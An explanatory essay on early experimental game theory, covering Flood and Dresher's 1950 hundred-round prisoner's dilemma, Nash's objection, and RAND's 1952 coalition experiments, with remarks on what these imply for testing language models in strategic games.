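# What early experimental game theory teaches about evaluating AI in strategic games

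## Games, equilibrium predictions and what an experiment can test

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide too. It took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. By early 1950, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation working for the US Air Force, were paying people pennies to play such games and comparing their moves with the theory's predictions. The moves often differed from the predictions, and the researchers disagreed about why. AI researchers now have language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play many of the same games, and they face the same disagreement. Judging either kind of result requires knowing what the theory predicts and under what conditions that prediction applies.

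### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the moves open to each, rules about who moves when and with what information, and payoffs, which are the numbers assigned to each player for each outcome. A strategy is a complete plan of play. If the players each move once, simultaneously, the plan is just the move, but in a longer game it must include a response to everything the other players might do.

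In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who favours one side, so the safe strategy is to choose at random with equal chances.

The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. Its name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets off more lightly by informing on the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet. With numbers in place of sentences, and Row's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

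| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better whatever the other player does. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

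Most games have no dominant strategy, and for those the standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches rises from 3 to 5. Some games have several equilibria. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, and the definition does not determine which to choose.

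A departure is play that differs from the equilibrium prediction for the game the experimenter set. It is not necessarily a mistake. If both players cooperate in the game above, they depart from equilibrium and earn three times what they would have earned at equilibrium.

### Repeated play and the last round

Players meet once in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the same players play the same game for several rounds, so a strategy can reward or punish earlier moves. This is not enough to sustain cooperation if everybody knows which round is the last, as an argument called backward induction shows.

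Suppose two players play the game above for three rounds, and each wants the highest total payoff. In round three, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect, whatever has happened before, and get 1 point each. In round two, both therefore know that they will get 1 more point whatever they do. Defecting is better against a cooperator (5 + 1 rather than 3 + 1) and against a defector (1 + 1 rather than 0 + 1). The comparison is the same in round one, with 2 points to follow, so both defect again. Each player finishes with 3 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 9. The same reasoning applies to a game of a hundred rounds, the length Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher chose for the first prisoner's dilemma experiment.

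The reasoning requires more assumptions about the players the further back it goes. In round three, a player need only look at the table. In round two, the player must also expect the other to defect in round three, and in round one, must expect the other to hold that same expectation. Some philosophers object that a player who has just seen the other cooperate might not still expect defection from then on. *Backward-Induction Arguments* answers that the conclusion follows only if the assumptions cover what players would do and believe even after a round of cooperation that the argument rules out. The paper also stresses that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

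A second argument reaches the same result without this difficulty. Suppose two strategies did lead to some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. That player could get a higher payoff by defecting in that round, and would lose nothing by defecting from then on, because both players were going to defect in the remaining rounds anyway. So the two strategies were not a Nash equilibrium. The proof is sound, but it is doubtful whether we should expect anyone to play this way. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tested this informally at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction would suggest.

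The argument depends on a known last round. Suppose instead that after every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, which makes four rounds on average, and that both players plan to cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Keeping to this plan earns an expected 12 points. Defecting at once earns 5 points, then 1 a round for an expected three more rounds, for a total of 8. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and with these payoffs it remains one as long as the chance of another round is at least a half. Changing one sentence in the instructions about how long the game will last can thus change whether the theory allows cooperation.

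### Money and utility

Experimenters pay players in money or points, but the theory's predictions are about utilities, numbers that represent what a player prefers, all things considered. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to define utilities from choices between gambles. A person whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if choosing the gamble with the highest average utility. For someone who takes a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100, the first $50 adds more utility than the second. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so games whose utilities differ only by a change of scale or by added constants count as equivalent.

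Utilities can be roughly measured. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes how Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did this in 1951. They offered people real-money gambles at varying odds, drew a utility curve for each person from the bets that person accepted, and used the curve to predict choices among more complicated gambles. The predictions were in the right direction but not very good.

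Risk is a smaller problem for anyone testing a game than the possibility that players may care what the other player gets. Suppose the payoffs in the table above are in dollars, and each player values a dollar to the other as much as 75 cents of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth $5.25 and defecting $5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3.75 and defecting $1.75. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy. Two such players who cooperate are playing the equilibrium of the game as they see it, but the experimenter records a departure from the predicted equilibrium. The intended game is the one the experimenter meant to set, with its stated players, moves, payoffs and length, and the perceived game is the one the player understands and values.

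The economist Jörgen Weibull's main complaint in *Testing game theory* (2000) is that experimenters take care over the moves and the money but simply assume the players' preferences, although without preferences there is no game to test. His example is a simplified bargaining game. One player offers the other either half of a sum or a tenth of it, and the second player may reject the tenth, which leaves both with nothing. If only money matters, the first player offers a tenth and the second accepts. But each player can rank the game's three possible outcomes in six ways without ties, so 36 different games are consistent with the same rules and payments. In some of them, the second player would rather both get nothing than accept a tenth. A first player who knows this and wants as much money as possible offers half, as game theory predicts.

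### Who played, and how

RAND hired game theorists because the Air Force had to plan against an enemy who would be planning too. The organisation began with General Henry Arnold, who led the wartime Army Air Forces and wanted to keep scientists working on air power after 1945. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* reports that he gave the project ten million dollars left over from his research budget, and that John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics division, recruited von Neumann as a part-time consultant in December 1947. *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says that the project started inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948. It lists game theory among the prominent subjects of the early research agenda. Of two July 1949 memoranda listed in The Black Vault's online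 archive, one concerns a duel between a bomber and a fighter, and the other applies game theory to telling friend from foe. A duel is close to zero-sum, but a nuclear stand-off is not, since both sides can lose. RAND's anniversary history explains that its researchers studied the prisoner's dilemma in depth because it bore on so many problems of strategy. Anyone advising generals on the assumption that opponents play equilibrium strategies had a practical reason to find out whether people do.

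In a game experiment with a language model, the experimenter's program sends the model a prompt that states the options, the payoffs and usually the number of rounds, and asks for a choice. The program then extracts a move from the reply, with some rule for replies that contain no legal move. In a repeated game, the program adds both players' moves to the prompt and sends the whole history back for the next round, because in the basic set-up the model retains nothing between requests. When two models play each other, the program runs a separate exchange with each and tells each one the other's moves. Replies to the same prompt can vary, so experimenters run each game many times. The payoffs are numbers in the text and no money is paid, so the experimenter has to assume, or tell the model, that a higher number is better.

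### The five assumptions behind a prediction

"Both players will defect in all three rounds" does not follow from the payoff table alone. It follows from the table together with five assumptions about the players:

1. They want the stated payoffs, and care about nothing else in the outcome.
2. They understand the rules.
3. They take the game to be the intended one, and not, for instance, one episode in a longer relationship or a test of character.
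4. They hold suitable beliefs about the other players: what the others want, and how the others will reason.
5. They reason correctly from what they want and believe to a move.

The second and third assumptions are easy to confuse, but a player can know every rule of a one-shot game and still treat it as the start of an ongoing relationship. Passing a comprehension quiz also proves less than it seems to. In *Method in Experiment*, the economist Vernon Smith (2002) remarks that a subject who answers the quiz correctly has shown an ability to think about the task as the experimenter does. He adds that in two-person games the instructions often matter so much that they amount to a treatment in their own right. On the fourth assumption, Weibull points out that even if both players' preferences are perfectly recorded, his bargaining game yields no prediction unless the first player knows or correctly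 guesses how the second ranks the outcomes. The fifth assumption seems harmless in a game with a four-cell payoff table but is plainly false in chess, where nobody knows the best move from every position.

When players depart from equilibrium, at least one assumption on the list is false, or the theory is wrong to claim that players who meet those assumptions will play an equilibrium. The departure alone is not enough to tell which. This is an instance of what philosophers of science call the Duhem-Quine problem. When a set of hypotheses together makes a false prediction, logic alone cannot identify the faulty one (Søberg, 2005, *The Duhem-Quine thesis and experimental economics*). Smith illustrates the problem with an example from physics. In 1905 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons that contradicted special relativity, and Einstein replied that either the theory was wrong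 or the experiment contained an error nobody had yet recognised. Within about a year another physicist had found a problem with the experiment.

Agreement with the prediction is also ambiguous, because a player can match the equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who wrongly believes that the aim is to finish ahead of the opponent will defect in every round, and so will a program that returns "defect" to any prompt.

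Smith considers the most common excuse for a departure from the prediction, that the stakes were too small, which is a doubt about the first assumption. Suppose the experimenter multiplies the payoffs by ten. If the players still depart from the prediction, a defender of the theory can keep asking for higher stakes, so no result will ever count against it. If the players now comply, the prediction holds above a certain stake, but the experiment found that stake and the theory doesn't specify it. Smith sees both outcomes as a problem for anyone who thinks that experiments simply refute theories. The second is still useful to the next experimenter, though. Smith thinks experimenters get this right in practice even when they get it wrong in their write-ups, because they raise the stakes or rewrite the instructions, whichever they doubt, and run the game again.

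## 1950: Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game and Nash's objection

In January 1950 two mathematicians at RAND, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, got two colleagues to play the same small game a hundred times in a row. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody called it that yet. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, saw it on Dresher's blackboard and made up the story about the two prisoners the same year. Tucker had supervised the doctorate of John Nash, who defined the Nash equilibrium and soon objected to the experiment.

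Mathematicians at Princeton were already playing games from the theory. Guala's *Experimental economics, history of* describes this as a way to illustrate puzzles and check intuitions, without much experimental design. Flood and Dresher's experiment was nearly as informal, and their report details the play of only one pair. But they chose the game carefully. Its equilibrium pays both players much less than cooperation does, so they expected it to be a hard test of the idea that people play equilibrium strategies.

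### The game and the players

These were the payoffs in pennies, with Row's first:

| | Column plays 1 (defects) | Column plays 2 (cooperates) |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 (cooperates) | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row plays 2 (defects) | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

The players chose between numbers, and the words in brackets are later labels. Defecting is the dominant strategy for Row (0 rather than −1, or 1 rather than ½) and for Column (2 rather than 1, or ½ rather than −1), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. The game is asymmetric, unlike the usual textbook version. Joint cooperation pays Column twice as much as Row, and Column makes half a penny a round even when both defect.

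Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) identifies the players as the economist Armen Alchian (Row) and RAND's head of mathematics, John Williams (Column). Each kept the sum of his payoffs over the hundred rounds. They learned each other's choice after every round but could not otherwise communicate. Alchian's written comments suggest that he knew cooperation paid Williams more. Nash's objection makes sense only if both men knew when the game would end.

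In *Testing Organization Theories*, Flood (1952) later proposed a different hundred-round game, this time planning to tell players more about what to aim for and less about each other. Neither player would know the other's identity or payoffs. The experimenter would urge both to maximise their own total and tell them that both could come out ahead if they worked together properly, although one might profit more. Alchian seems to have been trying to even up the two players' earnings, which a player can't do without seeing what the other earns.

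The earnings were as follows.

| | Alchian (Row) | Williams (Column) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect in every round | $0.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Both cooperate in every round | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| What they earned | $0.40 | $0.65 | $1.05 |

These totals are possible only if the two men cooperated together in exactly 60 of the hundred rounds and Alchian defected alone in ten more rounds than Williams did. The 60 rounds of cooperation earned Alchian 30 cents and Williams 60. Alchian's ten extra defections added 10 cents to his total and took 10 from Williams's, bringing Alchian to 40 cents and Williams to 50. The other 30 rounds were either mutual defections or pairs of rounds in which each man defected alone once. Either way, they earned Alchian nothing and Williams 15 cents.

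Each player also wrote comments between rounds, which William Poundstone reprinted in a 1992 book. *Fairness vs Goodness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a few of them. Williams immediately saw the point of cooperating, while Alchian took longer. Even after Alchian caught on, he sometimes defected because he thought they should end up with similar totals. Williams punished him for it, writing, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." Alchian complained, "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!"

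Alchian's aim was feasible. One reader of the post suggested that he should have defected once after every four rounds of joint cooperation. Four such rounds pay Alchian 2 pennies and Williams 4, and a lone defection by Alchian then brings both to 3. Over a hundred rounds each man would have made 60 cents, more than either would have made at equilibrium. But Williams would have made only 10 cents more than if both had defected throughout, and 40 cents less than with steady cooperation, so his resistance isn't surprising.

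The economist Barkley Rosser tells a similar story in a comment that Econlib (2013) reprinted. In his version, Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end. Rosser adds that Nash was so upset by the players' failure to defect that he reportedly gave up game theory. The claim about Nash is hearsay, and it fits badly with what he wrote about the experiment. Nash also later ran his own game experiments, which he and three co-authors published in 1954.

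### Splitting the difference

Dresher and Flood concluded that the result was evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play Nash equilibrium strategies. They thought a cooperative principle they called "splitting the difference" would better explain play in games like this one.

The principle came from work on bargaining. Suppose the owner of a used car would sell for $400 and a buyer would pay up to $600. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the theory of the time did not say which they should agree on. Splitting the difference gives $500. In *Some Experimental Games*, his report on the experiments, Flood proposed the principle as an addition to the theory for ordinary two-person bargains, with a used-car sale as the example. RAND issued the report in 1952, and *Management Science* published it in 1958. Flood judged that the principle worked satisfactorily in the six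 experiments and analyses the report covers. He also worked out a fair division of five parcels of objects among five people who valued them differently, and considered what would happen if some of these people formed coalitions. Players bargained badly when they had trouble judging what an outcome was worth.

Alchian and Williams's earnings are clear evidence against equilibrium play but only weak evidence for splitting the difference. If the players' fallback is what they would earn by always defecting, cooperation adds a dollar to their joint earnings. Adding half of that dollar to each player's fallback gives Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar, exactly what they would have earned by always cooperating. Alchian's actual 40 cents is close to that prediction and far from the equilibrium prediction of nothing, but Williams's 65 cents is closer to his equilibrium earnings of 50 cents than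 to a dollar.

The comments also suggest that Alchian did want an even split, but of total earnings rather than of the gain over mutual defection. Splitting the total evenly is better for Alchian than splitting the gain evenly, and worse for Williams. Flood and Dresher's principle is that players should meet halfway, but Alchian and Williams had different ideas of the starting point from which to measure.

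*Some Experimental Games* also suggests, based on one experiment, that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium, but Nash replied that Alchian and Williams had been playing one long game of a hundred rounds.

### Nash's reply

Nash sent his comments privately, and Flood and Dresher printed them in their report. His main objection was that the hundred rounds amounted to "one large multimove game". He wrote that an experimenter can treat the rounds of a repeated zero-sum game as separate, but not the rounds of this game. In a zero-sum game, no arrangement across rounds could leave both players better off than playing each round safely. Flood and Dresher's players could have made such an arrangement, and it was worth 50 cents to each.

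A complete strategy must specify a move for every situation the other player's earlier moves could create. A three-round game has seven such situations: one before the first round, two before the second and four before the third. With two possible moves in each, that makes 128 strategies. A strategy for a hundred rounds has to cover about 10³⁰ situations. Alchian's and Williams's choices in any one round therefore show little of their strategies, and a lone defection might be an attack, a punishment or an attempt to even the score.

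Treating the hundred rounds as one game does not rescue the players from the charge of departing from equilibrium, however, and Nash said so. With a known last round, the only true equilibrium still has both players defecting throughout. What changes is how much they lose by ignoring it. Nash had both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, a plan that game theorists now call a trigger strategy. Against an opponent who uses one, a player who starts defecting in a given round, and never stops, earns the following totals in pennies:

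| First defection | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Round 100 | 50½ | 101 |
| Round 99 | 50 | 100½ |
| Round 98 | 49½ | 100 |
| Round 50 | 25½ | 76 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 51½ |

As the table shows, the best response to a trigger strategy is to defect only in the last round. This gains half a penny for Row or one penny for Column, which is one per cent of what that player earns from steady cooperation. The small gain fits Nash's description of the trigger strategies as "very nearly at equilibrium".

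Backward induction starts from that last penny, but a player who mistimes defection slightly loses very little. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) take this point from a 1986 analysis by the economist Roy Radner. Suppose Row plans to cooperate until round 99 unless Column defects first. Whenever Column defects, Row earns at most 1½ pennies less than he could have by anticipating it perfectly. For Column, the corresponding loss is at most 2½ pennies. Defecting in round one against someone who would have cooperated to the end costs either player 49½ pennies, so anyone even slightly unsure of the other player's plans has good reason to wait before defecting.

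Nash also pointed out that the trigger strategies become an exact equilibrium if the game has no definite end. If the chance of another round is always one in two, the game lasts two rounds on average. Row then expects 1 penny from steady cooperation, the same as he gets by defecting at once and earning nothing afterward. Column breaks even when the chance is two in three, which makes the game last three rounds on average. Cooperation then earns him 3 pennies, and defecting also earns him 3, with 2 at once and half a penny in each of an expected two further rounds. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for the pair if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Column needs a higher chance than Row because he still earns something from mutual defection. Although Williams, who played Column, had less to fear from a breakdown, he tried harder to keep cooperation going.

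Alchian and Williams's game had a definite end, but Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason all the way back from the last. He compared the task to the Hangman's Paradox, in which a prisoner is told he will hang on a day he does not expect, and rules out the last possible day, then the one before it, until no day is left. He therefore expected players in so long a game to behave roughly as if it might go on indefinitely, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and perhaps a few tests of the opponent's nerve along the way.

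Nash kept the equilibrium as a mathematical result but no longer expected these players to follow it, because he dropped the assumption that they would reason correctly from the last round to the first. He now predicted that they would cooperate in nearly every round. This prediction failed too, because Alchian and Williams both cooperated in only 60 of the 100 rounds. They also resumed cooperating after defections, which players using a trigger strategy would not do. Nash found their inefficiency "really striking" and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

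That remark uses an unusual standard of rationality. Alchian and Williams cooperated far more than equilibrium play would allow, but too little to collect all the money available to them. Alchian's interest in equal totals would explain at least some of the lost money, but Nash doesn't consider in his comments that the players might want anything except their own pennies. The length of the game can't explain everything Williams did either. Another reader of the LessWrong post noticed that Williams cooperated in the final round, just after Alchian had defected. There were no later rounds to protect, so cooperating cost Williams a penny if Alchian cooperated and a penny and a half if he did not. Williams may have been careless, or he may have cared about something other than the money.

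Flood and Dresher welcomed Nash's comments but wrote that they "would not change our interpretation" along the lines he indicated. They gave no reason in that passage. They could have said that Nash agreed with them on the main point, since the equilibrium was mutual defection whether one treated the rounds as a hundred games or as one, and the players had not played it. Nash's complaint has more force against the other half of their conclusion. If cooperation was worthwhile because each player could punish the other later, the experiment could not separate a taste for sharing from a sensible fear of retaliation, so it revealed little about how the same people would have treated someone they met only once.

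### Rotating the opponents

To separate them, Nash proposed that the experimenter use several players, rotate the opponents, and tell nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. He predicted that the results would then be "quite different".

His proposal makes two changes, rotating opponents and withholding results, which have different effects. Withholding the results is enough to restore the one-round game, even with a fixed opponent, because players cannot reward or punish a choice they have not seen. Rotation alone does not quite restore it in a closed group, because a player who meets a defector may start defecting against others, and the damage may eventually reach the original defector. But players who see no results can't learn from them, so if they cooperate, the experimenter cannot tell whether they mean to or have misjudged the game. Later experimenters have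 mostly rotated opponents and shown the results after each game, and researchers who pit language models against each other now face the same choice between fixed and rotating opponents.

*Multiple Openings and Competitiveness of Forward Markets*, a report on a market experiment, notes that in theory neither change should matter for a game with only one equilibrium per round, but that people do behave differently in practice. Friedman and Oprea showed this difference by having groups of about ten students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play prisoner's dilemmas for money in 60-second periods, with a new, randomly chosen partner each period. A period was a single round in some sessions and eight rounds in others. In a third set of sessions, students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and watch their partner do the same. The payoffs and the length of a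 period were the same throughout.

After the first twelve periods, once behaviour had settled, both players almost never cooperated in the single-round sessions, but did so about 30 per cent of the time with eight rounds and nearly 80 per cent when they could switch freely. In later sessions Friedman and Oprea varied the number of rounds per period from two to 60. Cooperation was close to zero with two rounds and close to the free-switching level with 60. Backward induction predicts no cooperation at any of these lengths. Nash's looser argument fits these results much better, because the share of the total that a player can gain by defecting first shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

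Pairs varied widely around these averages. In the eight-round sessions, the most common result was no mutual cooperation, but in about a third of cases the pair cooperated at least three-quarters of the time. A single pair such as Alchian and Williams could have landed almost anywhere in that range. Still, their 60 per cent looks ordinary beside the long games that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran with fixed pairs in the 1960s. According to Friedman and Oprea's review, over 350 rounds those pairs cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time when the payoffs made cooperation easiest and less than 50 per cent when they made it hardest.

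Friedman and Oprea criticise these long games because each pair played the whole game only once, so nobody could learn from reaching the end. The 1950 game has the same problem. Several experiments since the 1980s have addressed it by having people play a series of ten-round games, each with a new opponent. After some practice, most players cooperate in the early rounds, but cooperation starts to break down around round five and is rare after round eight. Experience moved players towards the equilibrium in these experiments, but not all the way.

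In *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested two explanations for the cooperation that remains. They compared single rounds with ten-round games in which mutual cooperation paid each player 800 points, mutual defection paid each 350, and a lone defector got 1,000 while the other player got nothing.

One explanation is that some people like to cooperate. With these payoffs, a player who values cooperating at more than 350 points will cooperate whatever the other does. One who values it at between 200 and 350 will cooperate only if the other is likely to do so too. The other explanation is reputation, which the economist David Kreps and three colleagues worked out in 1982. A purely selfish player may cooperate early on if the opponent might be someone who cooperates until betrayed. In a two-round game with these payoffs, a selfish player needs to put the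 chance of facing such an opponent at about 31 per cent or more. In a longer game a much smaller chance can be enough, because each round of cooperation makes it more believable that the opponent is cooperative.

Neither altruism nor reputation fully explained the results. Some people cooperated in single rounds, where a selfish player gains nothing from a reputation, and the researchers estimated that 12 to 13 per cent of their subjects were altruists. Cooperation in the ten-round games was more common than altruism alone could explain, but it declined more slowly than the reputation theory predicts. Friedman and Oprea found almost no cooperation in single rounds, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate of altruists, because they counted rounds in which both players cooperated. If one player in eight cooperates, two strangers will both cooperate in only about one meeting in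 64.

Some early experimenters who repeated the game found less cooperation than Flood and Dresher had. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) reported more cooperation than other experimenters of the time and attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

Nash's claim about games without a definite end has held up fairly well. Experimenters can now set the chance of another round above or below the minimum at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, that minimum is one in four, and the researchers used chances of seven in eight and one in eight. Friedman and Oprea report in their review that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. In one experiment with a nine-in-ten chance of another round,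 individual players cooperated up to 85 per cent of the time. But people don't necessarily cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium. In a 2011 study by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, experience did not always increase cooperation, and the average rate was roughly 35 per cent, rising to 76 per cent with more favourable payoffs.

One reason is that a game likely to continue has many equilibria. Mutual defection is still one of them. Another is the pattern that would have given Alchian his equal totals, with one lone defection after every four rounds of cooperation. This pattern is an equilibrium if both players would defect for good once either broke it and the chance of another round is at least about 95 per cent. Steady cooperation, which Williams wanted, needs a chance of only two-thirds. Nash's argument explains why both men had reason to cooperate, but not which of these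 arrangements they should have agreed on. Flood and Dresher had meant their principle of splitting the difference to answer that kind of question.

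## 1952: RAND's bargaining experiments and Luce's second look at the data

Two years after criticising Flood and Dresher's experiment, Nash helped run a larger one with three other mathematicians, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering. They had people at RAND play games in groups of four, five and seven. The players could talk, form coalitions and share their winnings. The report appeared in the proceedings of a 1952 conference on decision experiments. According to Roth, the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan held the conference in Santa Monica for the convenience of RAND's researchers.

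Theorists agreed about the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but not about cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements. In *Decision Processes*, a review of the proceedings, Suppes (1955) lists five theoretical concepts that the RAND group examined. He calls the results tentative but "a worthy pioneering effort in a difficult field".

### Ten minutes to make a deal

*Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) reprinted the results of the four-person games along with long extracts from the report. Raiffa had run his own informal experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, and Luce, a mathematical psychologist, had a theory of coalitions to test.

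The experimenters told the players what each possible coalition would earn and gave them ten minutes to form coalitions and agree on how to divide the money. Players reported their agreements to an umpire, who announced them to the group and enforced them if nobody objected. The instructions urged players to be selfish and competitive, and the experimenters paid them in proportion to their winnings.

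There were two four-person games. In the non-symmetric one, the pairs earned these fractions of the total prize:

| Pair | Earns | Other pair | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3/4 | 3 and 4 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 and 4 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 | 2 and 3 | 3/4 |

A player alone earned nothing, and any three players together earned the whole prize. The symmetric game was the same except that every pair earned half.

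No division of the prize is safe in either game. A division safe from every trio would have to give each trio the whole prize, leaving nothing for the player outside it. Since every player is outside some trio, nobody would get anything. A theorist therefore has to explain why players settle on one vulnerable division rather than another.

The experimenters also tried a more formal kind of negotiation, in which players did not know who their opponents were and could only bid, accept, decline or counter-bid in a few set ways. The experimenters explained that a theory of unrestricted bargaining was still too difficult to construct. Nash had already proposed a way around this in a 1951 paper, which John Harsanyi quotes in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash proposed treating each step of the negotiation as a move in a larger game without binding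 agreements, and then analysing that game.

### One game in two forms

The experimenters ran each four-person game eight times in a plain form and eight times in a disguised form that the theory treats as equivalent. To see how the disguise works, suppose that in the plain symmetric game a pair earns 40 chips and a player alone earns nothing. Now give player 1 a bonus of 30 chips and player 2 a bonus of 10, and charge player 3 a penalty of 10 and player 4 a penalty of 30, whatever coalitions they join. Adding these amounts to the announced earnings gives:

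| Pair | Plain earnings | Disguised earnings | The two alone, disguised | Gain from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 and 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 and 4 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| 3 and 4 | 40 | 0 | −40 | 40 |

Bargaining can't change the bonuses and penalties, so in theory they should not affect who joins whom or how much anyone gains by joining. Nash had built the same idea into his theory of two-person bargaining. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the first of its four requirements is that the solution not depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utility. Presenting the same game in two forms tests whether people's play meets this requirement. Researchers now test language models in a similar way, by rescaling the payoffs in a prompt.

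The disguise affected the players. They tended to consider only coalitions with large announced earnings, and often overlooked that two players could both gain from a coalition with negative earnings. The pair with the largest earnings was the most likely to form, and it usually split the money evenly. In the example, players 1 and 2 would take 40 chips each, a gain of 10 for player 1 and 30 for player 2 over what each gets alone. Similarly, the experimenters observed that the player with the best starting position was the most likely to get into a coalition, but the player with the second-best often gained the most from the bargaining.

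The results fit two explanations. The players may have misread the game by forgetting to subtract what they could have earned alone. Or they may have understood the sums but valued the outcomes differently from the experimenters, thinking that partners should take home equal amounts. Alchian seems to have wanted equal totals in the 1950 experiment, even though his opponent started with an advantage.

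A strong starting position did not always help a player join coalitions. In another experiment from the same proceedings, Paul Hoffman, Leon Festinger and Douglas Lawrence gave one player an early lead. According to Suppes's summary, the other players then shut the leader out of coalitions, more so when the task seemed important and when they regarded the leader as a peer.

### The Shapley value and the trouble with averages

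In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to estimate what a player can expect from a cooperative game before the bargaining starts. In his method, the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives the amount they add to the earnings of those already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

In the non-symmetric game, player 2 adds nothing by arriving first, and nothing by arriving last because the other three already earn the whole prize. Arriving second adds 3/4 if player 1 or player 3 is there and 1/2 if player 4 is, for an average of 2/3. Arriving third adds 1/2 if players 1 and 3 are there and 3/4 if player 4 is there with either of them, which also averages 2/3. The four positions are equally likely, so player 2's value is (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/4, or 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/4 each for players 1 and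 3, and 1/6 for player 4.

Here are those values beside the average results, with the disguised amounts converted back to the plain scale:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | .25 | .33 | .25 | .17 |
| Average of eight plain runs | .20 | .43 | .26 | .12 |
| Average of eight disguised runs | .28 | .30 | .24 | .19 |

The disguised runs came closer to the Shapley value, but in the symmetric game, where every player's value is a quarter, the plain runs did. The players' averages in that game ranged from .21 to .29 in the plain runs, while in the disguised runs player 3 averaged .38 and player 4 only .16. All four players ended with exactly a quarter each in four of the eight plain runs and in none of the disguised runs. If the form made no difference and the runs were independent, all four equal divisions would occur in the same form, plain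 or disguised, about one time in 13.

However, the runs were not independent, because the same eight people played all 32. The experimenters changed the groups after each run to prevent permanent alliances. But eight people make only 28 pairs, and each run brought six of those pairs together, so the average pair played together about seven times.

Luce and Raiffa had a different objection to comparing the averages. If a theory allows several stable outcomes, each run should produce one of them, but the average of the runs may not be stable. For example, if half of all pairs of drivers on a narrow road keep left and half keep right, their average position is the middle of the road, where none of them drive.

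Player 2's results in the non-symmetric game show how an average can mislead. The average fell from .43 in the plain form to .30 in the disguised form, apparently because player 2 was sometimes left out of the coalition. That never happened in the plain form, but in the disguised form player 2 got nothing in three of the eight runs. In the other five, player 2 got between .38 and .54, and the average was .48, higher than in the plain form. Someone who saw only the overall averages could conclude instead that coalition partners gave player 2 a smaller share.

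The same objection applies when the averages agree with a theory. The averages over all 16 runs of the non-symmetric game were .24, .37, .25 and .15, which is close to the Shapley value. Luce and Raiffa accept that the value did quite well here but doubt that it would in general. If the presentation affects which of several stable outcomes the players reach, changing the presentation can change the average.

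Luce and Raiffa also questioned one of the three conditions from which Shapley derived the value. It requires the value of two games together to equal the sum of their separate values. Suppose players 2 and 3 can earn 1 together in one game, and players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together in another. Treating the games separately gives player 2 a half from each, for a total of 1, and gives players 1 and 3 a half each. But if the three play both games at once, players 1 and 3 can hold out together against player 2, and all three might settle on two-thirds each. Luce and Raiffa thought it unreasonable to expect people playing two games to play each as if the other did not exist. The RAND subjects, who kept meeting each other, also had little reason to treat their games separately.

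### What the experimenters made of it

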